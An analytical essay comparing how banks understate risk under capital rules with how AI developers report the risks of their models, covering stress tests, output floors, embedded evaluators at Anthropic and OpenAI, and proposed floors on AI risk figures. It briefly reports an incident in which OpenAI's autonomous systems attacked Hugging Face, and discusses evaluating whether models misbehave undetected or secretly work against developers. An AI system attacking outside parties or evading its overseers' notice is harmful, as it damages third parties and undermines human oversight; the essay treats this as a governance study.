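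FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests* reports that another governor conceded that publishing the scenario early could encourage banks to adjust their balance sheets to reduce projected losses. She thought the freeze on buffers limited the problem in 2026, since a better result would not lower a bank's requirement. She also urged the Federal Reserve to add exploratory scenarios, which could cover dangers such as the rise in interest rates that hurt SVB, without changing the requirement banks must plan for.

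The Federal Reserve adopted the final rule 6–1 on 30 September 2026, with Barr dissenting. The rule makes the yearly consultation compulsory. Bao reports that it largely follows the 2025 proposal. Banks with large trading operations will face two market shocks each year, and the larger loss will count. That should make it harder to prepare for the test by hedging against a single set of price movements. Bowman credited public comments with two of the rule's provisions, according to *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* (Campbell, 2026).

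Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the campaign group Better Markets, took Barr's doubts further. Bao reports that he thinks the test is becoming too empty an exercise to set capital requirements, and that supervisors should use it flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. That would leave more room for surprise, but it would bring back the complaints about fairness that led to the lawsuit.

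The Federal Reserve is better placed than OFHEO was to keep a published model up to date. It does not depend on Congress for its budget, and it can re-estimate its models without consulting anyone if the final rule keeps the proposed definition of a change. The one-way ratchet is harder to prevent, because each concession to the banks can be reasonable on its own. An early test will be the model for non-interest income, on which the Federal Reserve opened a new consultation the day it adopted the rule. Revenue was supposed to offset the weaker loss models, so a more generous income model would reduce that offset.

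## When a floor or a second model makes honest reporting pay

A bank has good reason to report its risk honestly if a false report would cost it more than it saved in capital. Supervisors can raise the cost by catching and punishing more false reports, or reduce the saving by setting a floor. Economists who have modelled the problem disagree about whether a floor is a good way to reduce the saving.

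### A risky bank that passes as safe

In *Why 'Basel II' may need a leverage ratio restriction*, Blum (2008) considered a supervisor who must rely on banks' own reports and has only a limited ability to identify or punish dishonest banks. Some banks are safe and some are risky, and a risky bank can hold less capital by claiming to be safe.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the reasoning. A risky bank should have capital of £10 million and a safe bank £4 million, so a risky bank that passes as safe saves £6 million. The supervisor catches one such bank in four and imposes a penalty as bad for the bank as having to find another £12 million of capital. The expected penalty is therefore £3 million, half of what the risky bank saves by lying, so it lies.

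Now suppose that every bank must hold at least £7 million in capital, whatever it reports. The risky bank then saves only £3 million by passing as safe, which is no more than the expected penalty. If a bank with nothing to gain tells the truth, the risky bank reports its real risk and must hold the full £10 million. With a floor of £6 million, lying would still pay, and the bank would hold only £6 million. Raising the floor from £6 million to £7 million therefore raises the risky bank's capital by £4 million.

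The floor makes each safe bank hold £3 million more capital than its risk warrants. If 90 of 100 banks are safe, the floor adds £270 million of unnecessary capital and £60 million of necessary capital. It can still be worthwhile if a risky bank's failure would do enough damage, but it is much easier to justify where risky banks are common.

The general condition is

floor ≥ risky bank's requirement − (chance of being caught × penalty)

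which here gives 10 − (0.25 × 12) = 7. If the supervisor could catch half of the liars, the expected penalty would be £6 million and the floor could drop to £4 million, which safe banks need anyway. If it could catch none, the floor would have to be £10 million and nobody would gain by being safe. Better detection and a higher floor are therefore substitutes, since every extra million of expected penalty lets the regulator lower the floor by a million. *Banks Next Top Model* (2022), a study of trading risk, also treats capital requirements and penalties as things a regulator should set together.

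A floor stops working when a bank can still save more by underreporting than it expects to lose in penalties. A bank that should have £20 million saves £13 million by reporting the minimum of £7 million, far more than the expected penalty. Only a floor of £17 million would make it report honestly, and that would more than quadruple the requirement for safe banks.

Expected penalties are probably smaller in practice than a supervisor would like. Begley and colleagues point out that a trading desk can understate its risk and go undetected if prices don't move much. Even when losses reveal the understatement, the penalty may come late enough for the bank to raise the missing capital in a better market.

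A supervisor can take only a limited amount from a bank that has lost most of its money. Blum's floor also helps here, because it leaves the bank with more to lose, an effect that the simplified version omits. Suppose the risky bank loses £3 million and the supervisor then discovers the lie. The supervisor can take at most £1 million if the bank started with £4 million, but up to £4 million if it started with £7 million. Shareholders with more of their own money at stake also gain less from gambling with depositors' money. For both reasons, a floor somewhat lower than the formula suggests may be enough.

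Wu and Zhao, in *Optimal Leverage Ratio and Capital Requirements with Limited Regulatory Power*, reach a similar conclusion for the long run. They find that risk-based requirements that ignore the bank's incentive to misreport are never optimal on their own, and that adding a leverage ratio can compensate for weak supervision.

### Smaller lies

In Blum's model, a bank can only claim to be safe or admit to being risky. A real bank can also understate its risk slightly, which weakens the case for a floor. Colliard (2015), in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, allowed for this by letting the bank choose from a continuous range of risk models. The bank knows which model is right. Its capital is fixed, so a lower requirement lets it lend more, and its depositors don't mind because they are insured. Reporting a false model also hurts the bank, because it has to persuade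 the supervisor and may mislead itself, and the harm grows with the size of the lie.

To extend the earlier example, suppose each million that a bank takes off its reported figure costs it £0.5 million in expected penalties. Beyond the first £6 million, each further million costs £1.5 million, because bigger lies are easier to spot. A lie of £6 million still costs £3 million. The table shows how much capital three banks would have under different rules, in millions of pounds.

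| Correct requirement | No safeguard | Floor of 7 | 4 plus half the reported figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 10 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| 20 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

The middle bank no longer has a reason to report honestly. It can report exactly £7 million, which saves £3 million and costs only £1.5 million in expected penalties. It then has more capital than it would without a floor, but less than it should. The riskiest bank understates its figure by £6 million with or without the floor. Colliard finds the same three groups: safe banks that report truthfully but must hold too much capital, banks with true figures a little above the floor that report just enough to reach it, and riskier banks that the floor does not affect.

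Under the rule in the last column, the requirement rises by only half a million for each million of reported risk. A lie then saves a bank no more than it costs, so all three banks report honestly. For a regulator who cannot penalise banks after the event, Colliard recommends this approach of making the requirement respond less to the bank's report across the whole range, instead of setting a floor. The rule still requires too much capital from the safest banks and too little from the riskiest. The regulator learns that the third bank should have £20 million but cannot act on it, because doing so would give the bank a reason to lie again.

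The numbers in the table flatter the flatter rule somewhat, since I chose penalties that it exactly offsets.

 

The floor would do better if small lies carried heavier penalties. But Colliard also objects that a floor forces the safest banks to lend less, which raises interest rates. Riskier banks above the floor then earn more on each extra loan, so they have more reason to understate their risk in order to lend more. In this model, a higher floor can leave safe banks with more capital and risky banks with less. Colliard applies the warning to leverage ratios, the Collins Amendment and floors based on standardised weights.

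The importance of this effect varies between markets. It requires safe and risky banks to compete for the same borrowers, and safe banks to find it hard to raise new capital, since otherwise they would not need to cut their lending. Colliard does not estimate the size of the effect, so it justifies watching banks above the floor more closely but is hardly enough to reject a floor.

A floor may also lead the banks it binds to take more risk. Acosta Smith, Grill and Lang (2017) show that a leverage ratio can have this effect, but they find that the additional capital should more than offset the added risk.

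### Penalties that come too late

Where a regulator can impose penalties, Colliard prefers them to floors. A bank that reported low risk would pay a heavy penalty if it suffered losses that were unlikely under its own model. A bank that knew its loans were riskier than that would expect to pay the penalty often, so it would choose the accurate model instead. If the models' predictions differ enough, the regulator can get truthful reports this way without requiring any bank to hold more capital than its risk warrants.

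Honest reporting is hard to enforce when the models make the same predictions for ordinary years and differ only about disasters. By the time a disaster shows that the optimistic model was wrong, a bank that used it to justify holding little capital has failed, and the regulator can no longer penalize it. Colliard shows that the regulator could still get honest reports by promising to rescue only those failed banks that had reported high risk, though few governments would want to make that promise.

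Without rescues, the regulator can require banks that report low risk to hold enough capital to survive the losses that would expose a false report. This resembles Blum's argument that a bank must have some wealth before anyone can fine it. Alternatively, the regulator can reward banks that admit to high risk by letting them keep more of their profits. The extra capital is more wasteful when most banks really are safe, and the reward is more expensive when many are risky.

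In the published version, Colliard (2019) adds supervisors who can audit models. Audits discourage lying but cost money, and fewer are needed when the capital requirement is less sensitive to the bank's report, so a less sensitive requirement is again best. A national supervisor may also prefer lower requirements than an international body has set, and tolerate biased models to get them. The chance of a bank being caught is then partly a political choice. An internationally agreed floor helps because a lenient supervisor cannot quietly waive it.

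### When closer monitoring backfires

Even if a higher chance of detection can replace a floor, demanding to see every model a bank has can backfire. In *Regulating a Model*, Leitner and Yilmaz (2016) study a bank that has to build models to learn its own risk, and show that it may build fewer if the regulator can use them against it.

In their example, scaled up here, a bank owes $100 million and can invest $100 million in a project that returns $200 million or nothing. The world can be in one of four equally likely states. For each state, the table shows the expected gain to shareholders and creditors together and to shareholders alone, in millions of dollars.

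| State | Chance of success | Total gain | Shareholders' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | −80 | −17 |
| B | 40% | −20 | 22 |
| C | 40% | −20 | −8 |
| D | 80% | 60 | 60 |

The regulator wants the bank to invest only in state D. Shareholders also want it to invest in state B, where the bank's other assets are worth little and creditors would bear most of the loss if the project failed.

The bank can build a detailed model that identifies the state, or a rough one that shows only whether the state is A. If the regulator sees everything, the bank with a detailed model invests only in state D, and shareholders expect to gain $15 million. With only the rough model, the regulator approves the project whenever the state is not A, because the project is worthwhile on average. Shareholders then expect to gain $18.5 million, so the bank builds only the rough model. The total expected gain is $5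 million.

Suppose the regulator instead promises to look only at the model the bank submits. The bank submits the rough model, builds the detailed one for itself, and uses it to avoid investing in C, where its shareholders would lose. The total gain rises to $10 million, so the regulator does better by limiting what it looks at, although the bank still makes the bad investment in B.

The result changes if the bank owes only $80 million. Shareholders then have more to lose from bad investments, and the bank builds the detailed model even though the regulator will see it. Full monitoring produces the best possible total of $15 million.

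Leitner and Yilmaz conclude that full monitoring is best when a bank gains either a great deal or very little from better information. A bank that gains a great deal will build good models anyway. If a bank gains very little, the regulator could encourage good models only by monitoring so rarely that it would learn too little for the restraint to be worthwhile. When the gain is in between, the regulator should monitor less to encourage better models. They also warn against setting capital from other clues to what a bank knows, because banks might respond by learning less. One such clue is the interest rates a bank charges, which were some of the best evidence in the German loan study.

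This recommendation would be hard to follow, because a supervisor would have to know how much each bank values its own models and keep a promise not to look even when it suspected trouble. But the argument is a useful answer to the hope behind Basel II that supervisors and managers would share one set of figures, because a bank that must hand over its best model may stop building it.

A model that does not come from the bank can help. Suppose the regulator already knows whether the state is one of A and B or one of C and D, and bans investment in A and B. The bank can no longer gain from investing in B, so it no longer has a reason to prefer a rough model. If it learns nothing more, it invests in both C and D, and shareholders expect $13 million. If it builds the detailed model, it avoids C and they expect $15 million, so it now builds that model under full monitoring. Leitner and Yilmaz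 find more generally that better public models lead banks to produce more information, although the regulator may then want to monitor either more or less.

### What a second estimate adds

A supervisor with its own estimate can also make the requirement less sensitive to the bank's report without making it less sensitive to risk. If the requirement is the average of the bank's figure and the supervisor's, a bank that takes £6 million off its own figure saves only £3 million. That is no more than the expected penalty, so the bank reports honestly. If the supervisor's estimates are right on average, the three banks that should have £4 million, £10 million and £20 million also end up with about those amounts, whereas the flatter rule gave them £6 million, £9 million and £14 million.

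That works only if the bank cannot influence the supervisor's figure. Suppose the supervisor's model uses the bank's own borrower ratings, and its estimate falls by £0.4 million for every £1 million the bank cuts from its own estimate. The bank then saves £0.7 million and risks £0.5 million in penalties, so lying is profitable again.

The standardised approach is a crude second estimate of this kind. Its risk weights are often wrong, but not because a bank wanted them to be, which is one advantage of the output floor over a plain leverage ratio.

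Honest mistakes raise a different problem, because the bank and the supervisor can make the same ones. Suppose each estimate has a typical error (a standard deviation) of £2 million, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are identical. The typical error of the average is

2 × √((1 + ρ) / 2)

and the typical gap between two honest estimates is

2 × √(2 × (1 − ρ))

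| Correlation of errors | Typical error of the average | Typical gap between estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £1.41m | £2.83m |
| 0.5 | £1.73m | £2.00m |
| 0.9 | £1.95m | £0.89m |

Averaging two estimates removes almost a third of the typical error if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging removes hardly any, and the two estimates nearly always agree, which makes both look more reliable than they are. For example, two mortgage models fitted to the same years of rising house prices would agree closely until prices fell.

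Dishonesty is easier to detect when two models share the same errors. If a bank deliberately takes £3 million off its figure, the resulting gap is about the size that two honest, independent models would often show. Between two very similar models, a gap of that size is more than three times the typical one and hard to explain as an honest difference. A supervisor looking for dishonesty should therefore compare a bank with others that use similar methods and data, while one looking for mistakes needs a model built differently. Neither comparison works if both estimates rely on the bank's understated figures.

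### Telling lies from mistakes

Penalties are meant to deter banks from deliberately understating risk. If a bank sincerely believes its model, a penalty can't make its report more honest and may only punish it for bad luck. Penalties may also make banks too cautious. Colliard cites studies that found banks' value-at-risk figures were too high before the financial crisis, and one of them suggested that the penalty for losses exceeding the figure was the reason.

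A floor limits the damage from both honest mistakes and deliberate understatement, as long as the reported figure falls below it. For honest mistakes it acts as insurance, and the objections about smaller lies and credit markets do not apply, because the bank is not choosing its model to save capital. Colliard accepts that a leverage ratio might help if poor models were the whole problem. For deliberate understatement, a floor works best when, roughly as Blum assumes, risky banks are not far above it and supervisors can detect even small lies. An independent estimate helps with both problems, and is the only one of these devices that can show a bank it made an honest mistake in a figure well above the floor.

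Honest mistakes and strategic understatement need different remedies, so it matters which is more common. Colliard proposes checking whether a bank's errors depend on how much it would gain from them, since honest mistakes should not. If reported risk falls when demand for loans booms, when a bank runs short of capital or when the formula is changed so that low estimates reduce the capital requirement by more, the bank is probably choosing its model with the requirement in mind. The studies of German and American company loans found such patterns, so at least some of the understatement was strategic.

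Colliard predicts that banks still above a new or higher output floor will start to report lower risk, because competitors bound by the floor are lending less. Researchers will be able to test this because the floor is rising on different dates in different countries. They can compare banks above the floor where it has risen with similar banks where it has not.

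## What AI developers report about the risk of their own models

Regulators can put a floor under a bank's risk figure because it is a number that goes into a formula. AI developers publish long reports about the dangers of their models, but they usually give the result in words such as "low", or as a level of ability the model has reached. The rules that require these reports allow either form.

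### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are dangers serious enough to affect society as a whole. Developers can comply by following a code of practice, which its chairs describe in *AI Act Documents* as voluntary.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) names four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a developer that signs the Code has to estimate the probability and severity of each. This resembles a bank estimating a probability of default (PD) and a loss given default, except that the Code leaves the format open. The developer may give a percentage range and a range of damage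 in euros, or a single word such as "moderate". It sends its full report to the EU's AI Office and publishes at most a summary, so the AI Office may have figures that the public has never seen.

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. Large developers must publish a framework for managing such risks. Before releasing a model, they must also summarise their risk assessment, its results and the role of any outside evaluators, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Every three months or so, they send the state a summary of the risks from using their models inside the company.

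SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A state lawyer would find it hard to prove that a rating of "low" was unreasonable or made in bad faith.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It too requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and it gives them 72 hours to report a serious incident. The office that will oversee them is part of the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises New York's banks. Neither the EU's Code nor the two state laws require a numerical probability.

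### Capability tiers

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the Californian and European requirements, states that the company estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The framework doesn't include those estimates, only tiers that describe what a model can do. In the middle tier for cyberattacks, a model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. In the top tier, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

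In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under a related framework, so it needed stronger safeguards. As a precaution, OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out.

But the probability of harm depends on how many people try to misuse the model and how often the safeguards stop them, as well as on the model's tier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year try to use a model for a major attack, the safeguards stop 99.9% of them, and 2% of the rest succeed. The expected number of attacks is 0.02 a year. If the safeguards stop only 99%, the expected number is 0.2 a year, ten times higher, although the model is in the same tier.

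Most of the underlying test results appear in system cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, and SB 53 lets developers put their risk summaries there too. The quality of these reports varies. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI came first for risk assessment because of its broader tests and use of outside testers. Anthropic had the highest overall grade, and three companies failed.

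### Risk ratings without numbers

Anthropic rates the risk its models pose as well as their abilities. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged there to be a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic has since published two full risk reports, in February and August 2026.

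*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the 186-page August report, picks out the changes. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims that their developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It also rated the risk from AI speeding up its own development as "low", but with less confidence, because its best tests had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. And it disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens how people use a model.

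For misalignment, the August report comes close to a bank's method. It defines an expected harm and splits it into parts, according to whether Anthropic has already seen that kind of misbehaviour and whether it would appear everywhere or only in certain situations. Each part is the product of, roughly, how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do and how likely it is that nobody stops it, just as a bank multiplies probability of default by loss given default. But Anthropic describes these terms in words, so the result depends on what number each word stands for. Two "low" probabilities multiply to 1 in 100 if "low" means 10%, and to 1 in 10,000 if it means 1%.

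Much of the argument also depends on the single claim that the models probably cannot misbehave without Anthropic noticing. If that claim is wrong, the absence of observed sabotage is poor evidence that the risk is low.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a critique of the August report, Mowshowitz welcomes Anthropic's decision to report both absolute risk and marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds given that other companies' models exist. Bank capital rules have no equivalent of marginal risk. A developer's marginal risk falls as its competitors' models become more dangerous, but a bank can't report a lower probability of default on the grounds that a competitor would have made the loan anyway. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic changed the definitions of its risk thresholds, which makes it harder to compare one report with the next.

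OpenAI is working towards safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. A safety case can end in a yes or no without stating a probability. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and again before release.

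No leading developer seems to have published, as a company, a numerical probability that one of its models will cause severe harm, though people who work for these developers do give numbers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told an Axios conference in September 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". That was a personal opinion about AI as a whole, including other companies' models and how governments respond to them. It therefore does not contradict a rating of "low" for two or three particular models, and a regulator could not use it as the company's figure for any of them.

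### The evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators lasting access to Anthropic, much like an employee's. He cited banking as a precedent, because regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). In October Anthropic announced that a team from the nonprofit METR had started work, and it also compared the evaluators to resident bank examiners (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

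The six METR staff have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), though it can require narrow redactions. Other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and weaker rights to publish.

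METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what an outside check can add. METR agreed with Anthropic's rating in the February report but found the report's evidence inadequate to support it (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). It also agreed with the August rating of "low", but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

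Readers cannot fully judge METR's reasons. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion study of how far AI was speeding up the company's research. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, on the ground that it might help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose this and to list the kinds of evidence affected. The public therefore has a second opinion from people who saw the evidence, which is worth much more than the developer's word alone, but it cannot rework the calculation as Frame and colleagues did with the American mortgage model.

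Comparing METR to bank examiners makes its arrangement with Anthropic look stronger than it is. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners, and they can use legal powers if it ignores them, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. METR does better on publication, since American bank examiners' reports are normally confidential. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff for the job and is too close to the company, and quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them.

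Evaluators' financial independence is another difficulty. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the two firms each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI. Anthropic conceded in the announcement that nobody had yet settled how to fund independent evaluation, or what evaluators should be able to see and report.

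### Narrower access at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is more limited than Altman promised.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access to OpenAI is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff have six weeks, starting in early December, to examine some of OpenAI's alignment tests and a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish anything about unreleased models, which are often the most capable ones. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

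Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of Apollo's arrangement. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

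Critics told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such work and that it expected to deepen the access over time.

Each of these evaluators looks at one company, under separate terms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an exception, a pilot it ran in those months in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models. Comparison across firms exposed the pattern in the German loans, so exercises of this kind may be more useful than a closer look at a single developer.

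The White House Accord on Super Intelligence may bring in more outside checkers, because the companies that signed it, including Anthropic, pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its four assessors as a way of keeping its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. If that is right, a company can keep the pledge while deciding for itself what access its evaluators get.

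### Set beside a probability of default

| | Bank's PD | AI developer's risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Borrower is more than 90 days late or unlikely to repay in full | Model contributes to a catastrophe, with definitions that vary |
| Period | One year | Usually not stated |
| Past cases | Many, for ordinary loans | Few, if any |
| Who can check it later | Supervisors, and researchers with loan records | Mostly evaluators whom the developer has let in |

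A missed payment is easier to recognise than a harm under SB 53, which requires that a model contributed materially. After a cyberattack, investigators may disagree about whether the attackers could have succeeded without the model. The period that a rating covers is even less clear. The 2025 pilot report was concerned with actions that contribute to "later" catastrophes, so a rating could be wrong for years before any event revealed the error.

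The lack of past cases matters most, because it makes understated risks hard to detect. If a bank estimates a 1% yearly probability of default on 10,000 similar loans, it should see about 100 defaults in a year, and 200 would be a clear warning that the estimate was too low. If ten AI developers each put the yearly chance of a catastrophe from their models at 0.1% when the true figure is 1%, there is still a 60% chance that none of them would have a catastrophe in five years, assuming the risks are independent. The closest equivalent in banking is a loan to a government, the type of borrower on which the 32 banks in the Basel Committee's exercise disagreed most.

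Smaller incidents are more common and could supply some of the missing evidence. NPR traces Altman's promise to one in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California, and from January 2027 the state will publish a yearly summary. But a California Legislature analysis of the bill says the summary will be anonymised and aggregated, so outsiders will not be able to compare a developer's incidents with its own rating.

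## Whether a floor under AI developers' risk figures could work

A regulator could put a floor under an AI developer's risk estimate, much as Basel III does for a bank's. It would publish a table that gives each model a standard figure, based on facts the regulator can check. The developer's own estimate could not count for less than a set share of that figure. The rule is simple, but it is hard to fill in the table and to decide what a developer with a high figure should have to do.

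### Proposals that borrow from banking

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a system based on Basel III for the models that developers use inside their own companies. It gives each model a score,

score = C × A × R

where C is the computing power that went into training the model, adjusted for how effectively the developer used it. A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach, meaning the share of other systems and users it could affect. Both run from 0 to 1. A high score would oblige the developer to do more testing and accept tighter controls.

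Mehta expects developers to game the score as banks game their risk-weighted assets, and proposes a remedy based on the output floor. The regulator would publish rules for setting A and R that any trained evaluator would apply in the same way, and the resulting score would serve as the floor. Developers would disclose their own score alongside the standard one. Outside auditors could check how developers had set A and R, and material misreporting would carry penalties.

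The proposal doesn't set a percentage for the floor, but its worked example can be used to test 72.5%. A hypothetical model has a C of 3 × 10²⁶ operations, an A of 0.70 and an R of 0.15, which gives a score of 3.15 × 10²⁵. Because the developer has disclosed only some of the tools the model can use, the regulator takes the top of the plausible range for A and R. That roughly doubles the score to 6.4 × 10²⁵ and puts the model in the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10²⁵. A floor at 72.5% of the higher score would be 4.6 × 10²⁵, just too low to keep the model in that tier.

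The bank percentage is about the right size for these scores, because they differ only by a factor of two. But the score is not a probability, and nobody knows how much more likely a disaster becomes when the score doubles. The score's scale also changes, because A and R compare a model with the most autonomous and most widely used models in the industry. If a competitor releases a more autonomous model, the first model's score falls even though the model is just as dangerous.

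Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) also propose a floor in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, but theirs is a level of capability at which every developer would have to add safeguards, not a minimum for a reported figure. To justify it, though, they estimate the harm a model could add, and a regulator could use the same kind of estimate as a standard figure.

Other proposals borrow an institution from finance instead of a capital rule. An article in Lawfare traces the idea of an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves under federal supervision. Google adopted that structure in a framework it published in June 2026. A month later Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a similar standards body funded by the industry. Such a body could write the table, but developers would then be funding the body that sets the minimum for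 their own risk figures.

### The formula with AI numbers

Translated directly, the bank rule becomes

figure used = max(developer's figure, x × standard figure)

where x is the share that the regulator chooses. Both figures must be numbers and must describe the same harm over the same period, whereas developers now mostly report words such as "low". The law largely leaves the methods undefined, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes. Developers that report marginal risk also measure it from different starting points, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). A regulator could not sensibly compare a developer's marginal risk with a standard figure for total risk.

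Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer puts the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack involving its model at 1 in 100,000. The standard figure is 1 in 1,000, and the regulator forbids general release above 1 in 20,000. The model passes without a floor, but with x at 0.1, the floor raises the figure to 1 in 10,000, which is twice the limit, so the model fails.

With x at 72.5%, the figure used would be about 1 in 1,400. A bank's modelled total might be 60% or 90% of its standardised one, so a careful bank can still gain from using its own model under a 72.5% floor. But two careful estimates of a catastrophe that has never happened could easily differ by a factor of ten or more. A developer whose estimate was only a third lower than the standard figure would fall below a 72.5% floor, so in practice the table would replace the developer's estimate. A regulator might want that,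 but it should then adopt the table openly instead of claiming to use both figures.

A lower x allows for errors in the table. If the regulator thinks the standard figure could be up to ten times too high, it can set x at 0.1 to keep the floor from exceeding the true risk. The next table keeps the two figures from the example and varies the true risk.

| True risk | Error in the standard figure | Figure used | Error in the figure used |
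|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 times too high | 1 in 10,000 | 10 times too high |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 times too high | 1 in 10,000 | None |
| 1 in 1,000 | None | 1 in 10,000 | 10 times too low |
| 1 in 100 | 10 times too low | 1 in 10,000 | 100 times too low |

The floor stops the model in every case, which is a mistake only in the first, where the developer's figure was right. The floor does not produce an accurate figure, even when the table is perfect. It protects against gross understatement, but it would often fail to catch a developer that understates its risk by a factor of three.

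A pass-or-fail limit also changes what x does. A bank's capital requirement rises a little with each increase in RWA, but an AI model either passes or fails. If x is 0.1 and the limit is 1 in 20,000, a model with a standard figure above 1 in 2,000 fails whatever its developer reports. Below 1 in 2,000, the floor doesn't affect the result, which depends only on the developer's figure. Choosing x therefore amounts to choosing that cut-off, and the regulator would do better to choose it directly than to argue about a percentage.

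Basel's single floor for the whole bank doesn't carry over well either. A bank's total covers thousands of loans, while one or two models may account for nearly all of a developer's risk. A single floor would also let a developer offset one kind of harm against another. If the standard figures were 10 in 10,000 for cyberattacks and 1 in 10,000 for biological weapons, the floor on the total would be 1.1 in 10,000. A developer could meet it with its cyber figure alone and report no biological risk. A separate floor for each harm would prevent this.

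A regulator that doesn't trust the numbers could apply the same rule to grades. If each grade covered a tenfold range of probability, a floor with x set at 0.1 would let a developer rate its model one grade below the standard rating, but not two. This would fit the way developers already report, provided the regulator defined the grades.

### Where a standard figure could come from

The table could combine what the model can do in tests, who can use it, which tools it can access, and how well its safeguards work. The entries below are invented and produce the example's figure of 1 in 1,000.

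| Fact about the model | Entry in the table | Running figure |
|---|---|---|
| Completes a simulated network attack unaided | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Anyone can use it | × 4 | 1 in 500 |
| Can run code and use the internet | × 2.5 | 1 in 200 |
| Audited safeguards stop four attacks in five | ÷ 5 | 1 in 1,000 |

Multiplying assumes that the factors are independent, and they may not be. For example, a filter that stops ordinary users does nothing against a thief who copies the model and runs it elsewhere.

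Anterola and colleagues build their estimate in a similar way, but in dollars. For each kind of cyberattack,

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P the chance that one succeeds and h the damage if it does. They subtract the harm that would happen without AI and multiply the harm with AI by a factor for access. The factor is 1 when the public can use the model through the developer's servers. It is lower for vetted customers and can be higher when anyone can download the model.

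They start from a published estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. Public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would then add about $68 billion a year. To bring that down to $1 billion, the developer would have to cut the model's exposure to 1.5% of its level under public access.

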